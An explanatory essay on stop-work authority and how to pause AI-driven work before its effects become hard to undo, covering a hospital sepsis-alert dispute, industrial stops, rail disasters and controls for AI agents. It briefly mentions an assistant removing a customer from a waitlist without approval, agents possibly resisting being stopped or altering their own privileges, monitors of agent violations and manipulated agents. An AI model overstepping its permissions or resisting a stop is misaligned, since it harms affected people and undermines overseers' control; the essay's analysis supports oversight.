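# Stop-work authority and the right to pause safety-critical work before AI outputs take effect

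## What stop-work authority is

Stop-work authority is a standing permission for workers to halt any task they believe is dangerous, whether their own or someone else's, without prior approval. Employers in construction, manufacturing, offshore drilling and other hazardous trades grant it by written policy, usually with a promise not to punish anyone for using it. It was developed for physical jobs such as crane lifts and excavations. In a growing number of workplaces, an AI system now recommends, schedules or starts the next step, and how well stop-work authority works there is an open question.

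Scientific American reported in February 2026 on a dispute over an AI alert at a Dignity Health hospital in Henderson, Nevada. The hospital's AI system had flagged a newly arrived emergency room patient for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse told Adam Hart, an emergency room nurse, to take the woman to a room, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys could not handle the usual large volume of fluid, and he warned that the excess might collect in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and insisted that he go ahead, but Hart refused.

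A physician overheard the argument and stepped in. According to the copy of the report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, the physician ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. In an earlier Associated Press account, published in the Manila Bulletin as *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, the patient received a slow infusion of fluid instead. She did not get the large standard dose in either version. The flag may well have been right, but the standard response to it looked wrong for a patient with failing kidneys.

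### Who acts, on whose task, and when

People confuse stop-work authority with four similar arrangements. The differences lie in who acts, whose task they act on, and whether they act before or after the harm.

| Arrangement | Who acts | On whose task | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-work authority | Any worker who believes the task is dangerous | Their own or anyone else's | Before the harm, or while it is unfolding |
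| Refusal of unsafe work | The worker who has the assignment | Their own only | Before or during the task |
| Hold point | A named person who must release the work | Whatever task is waiting | Before the step, every time, whether or not anyone sees a danger |
| Override | The person responsible for the decision | The decision on which the AI system gave a recommendation | Usually before the recommendation takes effect |
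| Whistleblowing | Anyone who knows of a danger or a wrong | Nobody's directly; the report goes to someone with power to act | Often after the harm, or after internal complaints have failed |

By these definitions, Hart refused unsafe work. He would not start the infusion himself, but the charge nurse could still assign it to another nurse. Stop-work authority would have bound her too, and nobody could have started the fluids until someone had dealt with the catheter. The override came from the physician. If the protocol had required a physician's signature before any large infusion, that requirement would have been a hold point, and the patient would not have depended on a doctor being within earshot. A letter to a regulator the following week would have been whistleblowing, which might have protected later patients but could not have helped this one.

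SLAC's *Stop Work Procedure* (2025), from a US Department of Energy laboratory, gives workers the authority both to refuse work and to stop it. Workers may decline a task if they reasonably believe it puts them at imminent risk of death or serious physical harm. They may also stop any work that exposes people to imminent danger. When a colleague tells a worker to stop, the worker must safely do so, "even if it is only a perceived hazard", and the two discuss the reason afterwards. For less serious concerns, SLAC has a milder measure called "pause work", in which supervisors resolve the concern through ordinary channels.

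The right to decline a task, as SLAC states it, concerns danger to the worker. In Hart's case, only his patient was in danger. Statutory refusal rights vary, but one that protects workers from the dangers of their own jobs may not cover a nurse protecting a patient or an engineer protecting the public. Much of the work that AI systems now direct could likewise endanger people other than the worker. Employers therefore seem to have good reason to put the broader permission in writing rather than assume that the law already provides it.

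Most policies also make stopping a duty. Maurer (2015), in *Stopping Unsafe Work Last Line of Defense*, defined the programs as giving workers both the responsibility and the obligation to stop work when they recognize an unsafe condition. Eric Bertolet, whom Maurer interviewed, wanted employees to be comfortable refusing unsafe work and employers to push them to notice when others work unsafely. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, point out that companies often have workers sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, which gives the employer a way to hold them accountable if an accident follows. A nurse who has signed such a pledge and then follows a bad AI recommendation could be blamed for it. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a worker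 who absorbs responsibility for a system's failure.

### Carrier decks, car plants and company policies

Safety researchers often trace the idea to a study of aircraft carriers. For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) followed two US Navy carriers through training and across the Pacific. They found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had the authority, and the obligation, to suspend flight operations immediately under the proper circumstances, without clearing it with superiors. They had expected the steep military hierarchy to run by the book. Officers might later review or criticize the sailor's judgment, but they would not penalize him for being wrong, and they would often congratulate him publicly if he was right. Sailors had this authority because events on the deck can move too fast for an appeal up the chain of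 command.

Rochlin and colleagues described this rule but did not measure how often sailors used it or what it prevented. The crew also had many other checks. As many as a dozen people might be listening while crews set the arresting gear, the cables that catch landing aircraft, and any of them could notice a wrong setting. By April 1987 the USS Enterprise had completed 250,000 arrested landings, with about a million individual settings, and no recorded setting error had led to the loss of an aircraft. The cross-checks, rather than the rule, may explain most of this record. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on such organizations, cautions that the units in the original research did not necessarily represent the larger organizations around them.

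Toyota's version began with vehicle quality, and Toyota UK's *Andon* describes how every worker may stop the line over a perceived threat to it. The company traces the principle to Sakichi Toyoda's power loom of 1896, which stopped itself when a thread broke. Toyota now applies it to machines that stop when they detect a fault and to operators who pull a cord. The andon is the signal board that shows where the problem is. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026) places the first andon on an engine machining line, probably in the 1950s, where workers may have pressed a button instead of pulling a cord. Ford had an overhead stop cord by 1931 that any worker was allowed and expected to pull. Toyota executives studied Ford's plants closely in 1950, though nobody has shown that they copied the cord.

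Pulling the cord on a Toyota assembly line calls for help and sets a deadline, rather than stopping the line at once as is popularly believed. According to a 1992 Toyota booklet quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), the worker pulls the rope, a numbered lamp lights, and the supervisor hurries over while the line runs on to the next "fixed position", the end of one complete job, where it stops. Lean Blog adds that the line stops there only if the worker and the supervisor have not solved the problem by then. Because the line stops by default if the problem remains, the pull has much more force than an objection to an AI output that lapses when nobody answers it.

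Company policies extended this permission to workers in oil and gas, construction and other dangerous industries. Maurer reported in 2015 that such programs were growing, and in 2021 Havinga and colleagues described them as common in many high-risk industries, often because a regulator had recommended or requested them. US offshore rules now require them. Multinational firms took the policy abroad, and *About Stop Work Authority (SWA)*, an account on a safety blog, says they brought it to Romania. The programs clearly resemble the practices on the carrier deck and in the car plant, but it is harder to show that companies borrowed directly from either. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposed extending the authority to junior technical staff, who could pause the training of an AI model if they were the first to learn of a threat.

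### How an AI output enters the work

An AI output becomes consequential once a person or a machine has acted on it and its effects can no longer be easily undone. Until then, it is a line on a screen or a message in a queue, and can be discarded with little loss. How long it can be discarded this way depends on how much of the work the system does by itself. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of the legal power to halt AI systems, Perez (2026) treats autonomy as a matter of degree, from a tool that only proposes actions for approval to a system that runs continuously unless a human overrides it. For someone who wants to pause the work, the level of autonomy matters most at the last step, where either a person or a machine puts the output into effect.

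**Advice.** A person reads the output and decides what to do. COMPOSER, a sepsis warning system at UC San Diego Health, examines more than 150 patient variables and sends an alert to a nurse. Ya Libnan's *When every minute matters* (2026) describes how the nurse then reviews the patient and can take the concern to a physician, who decides on care. The alert becomes consequential when treatment begins. Hart's case worked the same way. Staff also moved the woman to a room because of the flag, but they could easily have moved her out again. Fluid is far harder to remove from the bloodstream of someone whose kidneys are failing.

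Some AI systems draft an action that a person must approve before it takes effect. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) follows Susan, a fictional composite based on the experiences of real nurses, through a night shift in which she checks AI-generated orders for a patient, looks for errors and suggests corrections. If the patient can wait, a draft order can harm nobody until it is approved and someone gives the drug or performs the procedure. The approval step is a hold point, and its value depends on whether the approver has the time and knowledge to find errors.

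Some AI systems carry out an action themselves. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarizes a hospital study by Nahass and colleagues of an alert that automatically activated the rapid response team, the staff who hurry to patients in sudden decline. The alert has consequences as soon as the team sets off, because its members have left whatever they were doing. In the study, the automatic calls were associated with fewer inpatient deaths and more activations. Although this is only an association, it is a reason to hesitate before requiring human approval for every automatic action.

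Even an automatic action has a gap between output and effect. Perez points out that a model asked to send an email produces only a request, and the program holding the email account sends the email. Someone who controls that program can therefore block the action whatever the model produces. The gap may be too short for a person to use, and even a long gap is useless if nobody can override the output. At Susan's hospital, an AI system decides which nurses work each shift. It scheduled her for a night she had asked to have off, and she spent the whole week looking for anyone on staff who could override the schedule. She found nobody and came in.

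### The case for pausing before the act

In Henderson, pausing before the infusion involved a few minutes' delay and an argument, while pausing afterward could have meant treating a woman with fluid in her lungs. The general claim is that a pause is least disruptive and most effective before the act, provided someone notices the problem, dares to stop the work, and is listened to.

Delay can also do harm, and in sepsis the harm can be serious. In a study of 6,217 patients, the introduction of COMPOSER coincided with a 17% relative fall in hospital deaths from sepsis, or 1.9 percentage points, and patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses passed the alert on to physicians. The study was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospitals may explain part of the improvement. But if COMPOSER caused even some of it, a nurse who holds up a correct alert puts the patient at risk.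 The case for stop-work authority therefore depends on pauses being short and objections being right often enough to justify the delay.

Perez had two language models code about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained. This suggests that harmful systems often keep running. However, the figure does not show how often early pauses succeed, because work that someone pauses in time often leaves no incident to record.

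Hart noticed the catheter because he examined the patient. A colleague who saw only the alert would have had less reason to object, and might also have been prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when available evidence contradicts it.

People who notice a problem may not act, even when anyone is allowed to stop the machine and the stop button is marked. Perez recounts the death of Steven McCluskey, who fell at the bottom of an escalator at a transit station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. His shirt tightened around his throat, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. At work, stopping also has a personal downside. According to Lean Blog, a lamp lights over a worker's station as soon as they pull the cord, while a defect they let pass causes trouble later, for someone else. The blog cites a 2007 BBC report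 that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, and workers at Ford's Dearborn truck plant about twice a week. These figures are second-hand and don't account for differences between the plants, but a difference in the number of problems is unlikely to explain a thousandfold gap.

The condition of being heard nearly failed in Henderson. The charge nurse listened to Hart's objection but told him to go ahead, and the patient was spared the full dose because a physician happened to overhear.

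## How a worker's pause differs from an emergency stop

When Adam Hart refused to start the fluids in Henderson, he was objecting to a treatment that nobody had begun. Shutting down the sepsis system wouldn't have helped, because it had already sent its alert and the charge nurse's instruction would still have stood. With an emergency stop, someone presses a button or pulls a cord to halt a machine that is already running. An automatic trip needs no person, because the equipment shuts itself down when a measured value, such as pressure, crosses a set limit. Each of the three covers dangers that the others miss, and each can also cause harm.

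| | A worker's pause | Emergency stop | Automatic trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it acts on | A task, including steps that nobody has started | A machine already running | Equipment or a process that sensors monitor |
| Who or what starts it | Any worker | Anyone who can reach the device | Sensors and control logic |
| Evidence it needs | A belief that the task is dangerous | A hazard that someone can see or hear | A reading beyond a limit that engineers set in advance |
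| Speed | As long as it takes to speak up and get an answer | A person's reaction time plus the machine's stopping time | The equipment's response time, with no wait for a person |
| Danger of the stop itself | Delay, or a job left half done | Falls, dropped loads, damage from an abrupt halt | A disturbed process, or a needless shutdown after a false reading |
| How it fails | Nobody notices, nobody dares, or nobody listens | Nobody presses it, or someone presses it without cause | The sensors miss the hazard, the limit is wrong, or someone has disabled the logic |

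The three overlap in practice. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller uses stop-work authority by hitting the emergency stop, because a shout would probably come too late. But a crew about to lift a load too heavy for its crane has nothing running to switch off, so somebody has to object to the plan.

The three also differ in the evidence they can use. An automatic trip compares a reading with a number engineers chose beforehand, so it responds only to dangers they foresaw and could measure. A worker can also object to a danger nobody foresaw. Hart's reason was a dialysis catheter combined with a standard dose of fluid. A hospital could program its software to catch that combination, and perhaps should, but someone would have to think of it first.

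### What an emergency stop does

Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, an emergency stop is quite different from an ordinary off switch. Perez quotes clauses saying that the function is "initiated by a single human action" and "shall override all other functions". The person pressing the button doesn't have to log in, confirm a choice or give a reason, and the machine isn't allowed to finish its cycle first. A frightened person can therefore use the device at once, but needless stops are also easy.

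IEC 60204-1, a companion standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately, leaving a bench grinder, for example, to coast to rest. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts power, as when a robot arm carrying a heavy part uses its own motors to slow down. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on, so that a milling machine's motors can, for example, hold the cutting head in position while the operator measures the workpiece. ISO 13850 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, since a machine that still has power can move again.

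Designers need the choice between categories 0 and 1 because the quickest stop is sometimes the more dangerous one. A robot arm that loses power in mid-swing may drop its load. Perez cites a 1989 Washington Post report on the escalator "glide stop", a routine halt that brings the steps to rest within 60 inches so that riders keep their footing. The emergency button stops the steps at once and can injure people. Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicizing its buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

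### Shutting down a plant in sequence

Operators cannot safely stop a refinery or a chemical reactor the way a rider stops an escalator. The plant holds material that is hot, under pressure or still reacting, and the running process keeps it under control. Perez explains that cutting the power or closing a valve without regard to the state of the plant can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. For example, if a reaction generates its own heat and operators switch off the cooling pumps along with everything else, the temperature may climb until the vessel fails. They would normally cut the supply of raw material first and keep the cooling running. US safety law allows for this. Even when a court halts work because of an imminent danger, its order cannot bar the people needed to end the operation "in a safe and orderly manner".

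Automatic trips in such plants come under IEC 61511, the standard for safety instrumented systems. Each system has sensors that measure the process, logic that compares the readings with set limits, and valves that move when a reading crosses a limit. This brings the plant to a safe state, in which the halted process can be left without causing harm. In a common design, the valves need power to stay in their running positions, so a power cut or a broken signal wire also sends the plant toward its safe state. Perez notes that this design is the dominant industry practice, although the standard does not require it.

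The trip is one of several layers of protection. Operators respond to alarms before it activates, and relief valves and physical containment provide protection if it fails. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, the operators' response failed. High-pressure alarms began sounding at 2:51 a.m., but staff attributed them to condensate in the vent pipes, a familiar nuisance. The actual cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. The instruments had detected the pressure correctly, but an alarm leaves the diagnosis to a person, and these alarms resembled many earlier harmless ones.

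A trip avoids that weakness, but it depends on its own logic staying intact. In 2017, malware later named Triton accidentally shut down a petrochemical plant that press reports placed in Saudi Arabia. Its makers had built it to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, and investigators found it only because of the shutdown. Anyone who puts automatic limits on an AI system therefore has to make sure the system can't change them. In its summary of interagency guidance on AI agents, the law firm Reed Smith similarly lists prohibiting agents from modifying their own privileges as a precaution.

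### Lac-Mégantic

The disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, began with a parked train. On the evening of July 5, 2013, an engineer left a freight train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, about seven miles above the town. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain pressure.

Later that night, the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab, as the railway's instructions directed. This left nothing supplying the air brakes, and the pressure leaked away. Shortly before 1 a.m., the train began to roll. It derailed in the center of town at about 1:15 a.m., and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

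Switching off a burning locomotive would ordinarily be a sensible emergency stop. Here it was disastrous because the engine was also keeping the train's air brakes charged, and the people who switched it off did not realize the train depended on it. A parked train is safe only if it stays put without power or anyone attending it. Setting enough hand brakes would have ensured that.

Regulators responded by changing the rules for leaving a stopped train. Transport Canada ordered railways to protect unattended locomotives from unauthorized entry and to remove the reverser, the control that sets the direction of travel. It also barred them from leaving a locomotive unattended on main track while it is coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods. The US Federal Railroad Administration issued a similar order.

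An AI system may likewise be doing a second job that people discover only when they switch it off. If software adjusts a hospital's infusion pumps, staff need to know whether stopping the software leaves each pump running at its last rate or turns the pump off. Either could be wrong for a particular patient. Perez imagines an agent that controls a country's energy supply and diverts power from its desalination plants. Even after the agent was halted, the plants would take days to return to capacity.

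### Perez's four types of stop

Perez sorts stops into four types, each with a typical case. An escalator is a simple stop, where the hazard is visible, anyone may press the button, and stopping usually makes people safer. A process plant needs trained operators to shut it down in sequence, because an abrupt halt can cause a disaster. Railway stops must be coordinated, since stopping one train changes what is safe for the trains around it. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement, can combine all these problems, with its activity spread across models, tools, cloud services and several companies. Perez does not strictly rank the types, and a real case may have features of more than one.

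The railway is probably the most useful comparison for AI systems that feed one another. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, when a train stopped on the line, its guard had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box sooner, fixing small explosive charges to the rail on the way. A driver who set one off had to stop, then proceed cautiously, and had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. Stopping a train safely therefore included protecting it from the next one. An employer that pauses one AI system has a similar duty toward any other system still acting on the paused system's last output.

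Coordination also limits what a passenger's alarm can do. On current trains, according to Perez, the alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who may continue to the next platform so that people can get off safely. This is sensible, but passengers may think they are being ignored. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, people in a smoke-filled carriage used the alarm, but nothing seemed to happen and the doors stayed shut. Around thirteen passengers, including some children, got down onto the track instead. At Clapham Common in 2023, in a similar incident, around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got out by themselves. The alarms had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers that the driver had received them. A worker who calls a halt to AI-directed work could just as easily conclude that nobody has heard.

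Needless stops also cause more disruption on a network. In 2018, the train operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious alarm activations, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

### What stopping an AI agent leaves running

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but a button that stops an agent does not control work the agent has already sent elsewhere. Gulf News gives a hypothetical example in which an agent sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so the business would have to find out whether it was pending, complete or still possible to block. Tasks the agent has scheduled may also run after it stops, because another program often holds the schedule. In Perez's view, a clean stop has to close each of these separately.

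Some actions cannot be undone once an AI agent has taken them. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse. Pressing a stop button a second later would not have put that customer back on the list. The harm in this case was trivial, but an agent with access to hospital appointments could remove a patient from a waiting list in the same way.

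In interim advice on AI agents, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organizations they should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" and halt an agent's activity immediately (quoted by Turner in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*). It adds that stopping the AI process itself may not be enough. Organizations may also need controls that quickly restrict network access and cut communication between the agents and the infrastructure running their models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates the advice to August 20, 2026, and reports that formal guidance will replace it.

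Both cuts make sense because an agent is usually a program that sends its current situation to a model, often on another company's computers, receives the next step and carries it out. Cutting the link to the model stops the program from getting new steps, and cutting network access stops it from reaching the systems it would act on, even if it has already received a step. Perez adds the option of revoking the passwords and digital keys that the program uses. None of these measures can recall a payment that a bank has already received.

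Preparation determines how much a stop can achieve. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity, which should let staff cut off one agent without disabling the rest. It also recommends keeping records of agents' actions that are available in near real time and afterward, and protected against alteration where possible. Without these records, staff who halt an agent may have no reliable list of the messages and tasks it left behind. The advice seems sound, but the agency expects effective practices to change as evidence develops.

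The stop categories for machines have rough counterparts for AI agents. Killing an agent's process at once resembles category 0, and may leave a customer's record half updated. Letting the agent complete or undo its current transaction before revoking its access is closer to category 1. Suspending the agent with its access intact resembles category 2. That may suit a routine check of its work, but it is a poor choice when someone suspects the agent of exceeding its task, because the agent could resume with all its permissions.

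The NCSC also advises organizations to specify in an agent's instructions when it should stop and seek human approval, but warns them not to rely on instructions alone. The guidance that Reed Smith summarizes likewise recommends fixed human control points, so that the AI system does not decide when to check in. An AI system may also resist being stopped, which is another reason to put the controls where it cannot change them.

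### Choosing the means of stopping

The choice depends on how people can detect the danger and how much time they have before the harm. A person needs to judge a hazard before the act when the hazard depends on circumstances that no instrument measures and the effect would be hard to undo. The infusion in Henderson was such a case, and so is a payment to a supplier whose bank details have just changed, because a technically correct transfer may still go to a thief. In these cases, a worker should be able to hold the step before it takes effect. If the danger recurs often enough, the employer can make the pause a permanent hold point.

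An emergency stop suits a hazard that becomes visible while the work is running, provided someone is watching, can reach the control in time and knows that the halted system will be safe. Conveyors and escalators meet these conditions. An agent that sends faulty emails might also meet them, if it sends them slowly enough for an employee to notice after the first few. The NCSC suggests that organizations experiment with agents during office hours, when more people are available to oversee them, before extending the work to nights and weekends.

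When harm can arrive faster than a person can react, the stop has to be automatic. Perez describes an agent that liquidates an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. The owner could set a limit in advance on the value or number of trades, and the program holding the account could block any trade beyond it. But an automatic stop acts without anyone checking whether the halt is safe, so it should trigger the least disruptive action that removes the danger. Holding back a trade is usually easier to put right than disconnecting a hospital's network. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the NCSC similarly wants organizations to identify the lowest-risk actions to automate when defending against cyberattacks. Dave Chismon of the NCSC cautions that researchers still need better ways to prove that these actions are low risk.

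Some harms happen too fast for a person to stop and are too hard for an instrument to recognize. In these cases, the employer has to limit in advance what the system can do. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, warned after several incidents with AI models that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough". Perez observes that no rule can shorten the distance a train needs to brake, but a speed limit can ensure it has enough room to stop. Similarly, an employer can deny payment permissions to an agent that only needs to check invoices.

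## Where to place the pause between an AI output and its effect

The pause belongs just before the step that makes a mistake much harder to correct. Suppose a company lets an AI system approve its suppliers' invoices. A clerk can cancel an approved payment in seconds while it waits in the company's accounting program, but once the money reaches the recipient, the company has to ask for it back.

To decide where to place the pause, the employer lists every step from the AI output to its effect and marks the first one that would be hard to undo. The time an output waits before that step is its hold time. Before the hold time runs out, someone has to notice the problem, decide to stop, and act, and the stop has to reach whatever carries out the step. If this takes longer than the hold time, the employer has to change the work, because telling staff to hurry is unlikely to make up a large difference.

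### Finding the first step that is hard to undo

The table follows one payment through an invented company, whose accounting program sends a batch of payments to the bank every half hour.

| Step | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|
| The AI system approves the invoice | A clerk changes its status |
| The accounting program adds the payment to the next batch | A clerk deletes one line |
| The program sends the batch to the bank | The bank cancels the payment, if the company calls in time |
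| The bank pays the recipient | The recipient agrees to return the money, or the company sues |
| The recipient moves the money elsewhere | Often nothing works |

Here the pause belongs before the batch leaves for the bank. The bank might still cancel a payment after that, but the company can't count on it. A check right after the AI system's approval would also come in time, but the clerk would waste effort on invoices that a colleague later withdraws, and somebody could change the bank details between the check and the payment. A later check avoids both problems, as long as it leaves enough time to act.

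It is often hard to tell whether a step can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts AI agents' actions into five classes by how fully they can be reversed. It sets three conditions for an exact reversal: a complete record of the earlier state exists, whoever makes the repair already has the power to restore that state, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Under the last condition, a disclosure cannot be fully reversed, because deleting a message does not make its readers forget it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly notes that canceling an agent's action does not remove data already copied.

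Waghmare and Sufi gave draft labels to 536 tools that agents can use, such as functions for editing files or managing payments. Of the 203 that do more than read data, they put 115 in the most severe class. One of them then rated a sample again with the help of an AI system. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the original label, 67 were more severe and six were milder. There was no independent second reviewer, so the results don't establish which labels were right. But when the ratings differed, the second was usually more severe, so a designer who is unsure about a step should probably treat it as harder to undo than it looks.

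Undoing a step can also do more damage as time passes. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file that an agent had edited, they got the original text back but wiped out changes another person had made since. Deleting a database table that an agent had created also deleted a row somebody had added later. The employer's list should therefore show how long each step can be undone without such losses.

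The risk of a step also depends on what the agent did earlier. Opening a web page is usually harmless, but an agent that has just read a customer's file could leak the file's contents through the web address it requests. Once an agent has read data, the two researchers' software therefore assigns the most severe class to any step that could send data out, unless the employer has approved the destination.

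### Comparing the hold time with the time to stop

In the invented company, a clerk checks the queue of approved payments every 20 minutes, so a bad payment may go unseen for that long. The clerk then takes five minutes to decide and one to mark the payment, and the program takes two more to remove it from the batch. Stopping a payment can therefore take up to 28 minutes, just under the half hour between batches.

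Few payments wait the full half hour. A payment that the AI system approves ten minutes before the batch leaves has a hold time of ten minutes, and one it approves at the last moment has almost none. The average payment waits 15 minutes, while the average stop takes 18, so the clerk would often be too late. The employer needs to compare the slowest plausible stop with the shortest hold time.

Program logs usually show how long outputs wait. People's response time is harder to estimate without a test, but employers can measure it by planting a faulty output and timing the response. They should keep timing until the program has blocked the step, because a clerk may press "cancel" well before the cancellation takes effect. Perez points out that if a stop command arrives even seconds late, the harm may already have happened.

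A warning that comes several steps before an AI agent's violation can still leave a person little time to act. Perez cites a 2026 study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a monitor detected 94.7% of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If each step took two seconds, a person would have about seven seconds to read the warning, understand it and respond. That is probably too little time for a human reviewer, though an automatic hold could take effect within it.

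### What to do when the hold time is too short

If a named person must approve each output before its release, no one has to rush to stop it before it takes effect. Perez notes that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes a standard catalog of software risks, recommends human approval before consequential actions by AI systems. Requiring approval delays every output, including the good ones.

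Lengthening the delay is often easier. The invented company could set its program to send only payments that the AI system approved at least 40 minutes earlier. Every payment's hold time would then be longer than the 28 minutes that the slowest stop takes, and suppliers who normally wait weeks for their money would hardly notice. The delay helps only if somebody is watching the queue, because otherwise the same bad payments will just go out later.

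Some work can't wait for review, but the employer can limit how much harm it does before a person checks it. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a paper on military AI agents, proposes an "irreversibility budget". Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (irreversible). When the agent's running total reaches a set limit, it must pause and ask a person to authorize it again. With a limit of 1, for example, ten actions scored at 0.1 would make the agent pause. The budget addresses harm that builds up in small steps, none of which would worry a reviewer.

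If the agent checks the total only after acting, a single action scored at 1 uses up the budget before the pause begins. The proposal partly addresses this by having the agent show its operator the steps it plans and the budget they would use. A safer version would use a program that the agent can't alter to check the total before each action.

The remaining choice is to automate the stop. The company's program could hold any payment to a supplier whose bank details changed in the past week. The rule would hold payments to suppliers who really have switched banks as well as payments to thieves, but the hold gives a clerk time to phone the supplier and check.

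### Approval before release or objection afterward

If the reviewer is asleep or busy, a system that requires approval does nothing, while a system that allows objections goes ahead. Employers should choose between them mainly by which result would do less damage.

Requiring approval can quickly become a burden. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recordings of an AI agent to see how often different rules would have required a person's permission. Their own rule would have triggered 1,904 requests in 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 per run. It would also have paused the harmful action in all 29 runs where an attacker had manipulated the agent and the researchers could identify that action. A rule covering only high-severity actions would have triggered 1,087 requests in the harmless runs but paused only nine of the 29 harmful actions.

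The replay covered one older AI model. The advantage over a simpler rule that separated reading from writing came entirely from treating web visits as possible leaks. The replay also did not test whether a person would have refused the harmful actions when asked, and a reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may well approve a dangerous one too.

Handling objections takes far less staff time than approving every output, because staff review only the outputs that somebody disputes. Objections can also come from people who know things the reviewer doesn't. For example, a customer would know that she never asked to close her account, even if the closure looked fine to the employee approving it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends giving each action an identifier so that anyone affected can refer to it. A customer should not need access to an employee's software to get a record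 corrected. The paper also recommends a named reviewer and stated remedies. But an objection made after an output takes effect can only help repair harm, and some of the people affected may never learn what happened.

The paper's general rule is that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. This seems right, and it lets an employer use both methods in one workflow. The invented company could require approval for payments to new bank accounts, let routine payments go out after 40 minutes unless someone objects, and correct misfiled invoices when someone complains.

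### When a pause is worth its cost

A simple comparison shows how suspicious someone needs to be before pausing. Let *p* be the probability that the output will cause harm, and *L* the loss if it does. Let *q* be the share of that loss a pause would prevent, and *c* the loss caused by pausing, including any harm from the delay.

Without a pause, the expected loss is *pL*. With a pause, the employer pays *c* and still expects to lose the part that the pause fails to avert, which is *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. Pausing is the cheaper choice when

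*c* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L* < *pL*

which simplifies to

*p* > *c*/(*qL*).

Suppose a pause costs $2,000, the harm would cost $1,000,000, and the pause would avert 80% of it. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of harm is above the threshold of $2,000 ÷ $800,000, or 0.25%. A worker who stops the job 400 times and is right once breaks even, because the 400 pauses cost $800,000 and the one justified pause saves the same amount. An employer that judges workers by how often their pauses prove necessary would therefore discourage many pauses worth making.

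The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. If the pause comes so late that it averts only 10% of the loss, the threshold rises eightfold, to 2%. If the loss is only $5,000, pausing is justified only when the output is at least 50% likely to cause harm. If the delay itself does damage and pausing costs $100,000, the threshold for the million-dollar harm is 12.5%.

A worker on a night shift can't tell a 0.2% chance from a 0.3% chance, so the formula is more useful to the people who write the rules, who can work out roughly where the threshold lies before anyone has to decide in a hurry. When the possible loss is very large and pausing does little harm, any specific unresolved doubt will usually justify a pause. However, the formula treats the harm from pausing and the possible loss as if both fell on one party. A worker who would bear the harm from pausing, while someone else would bear the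 loss, has a personal reason to demand much stronger evidence than the formula requires.

### The load on reviewers

A pause that is worthwhile in a single case can still create more review work than staff can handle. For example, an AI system might produce 2,000 outputs a day, of which 0.5%, or ten, are faulty. If the staff who check them notice 70% of the faults and mistakenly stop 2% of the sound outputs, they catch seven faults and stop about 40 sound outputs. At 20 minutes each, the 47 or so pauses take 15.6 hours to review. The table compares this invented case with two variations.

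| | Original case | AI system improves to 0.1% faulty | Staff stop only 1% of sound outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs per day | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Faults caught | 7 | 1.4 | 7 |
| Sound outputs stopped | 39.8 | 40.0 | 19.9 |
| Total pauses | 46.8 | 41.4 | 26.9 |
| Share of pauses justified | 15% | 3% | 26% |
| Review time | 15.6 hours | 13.8 hours | 9.0 hours |

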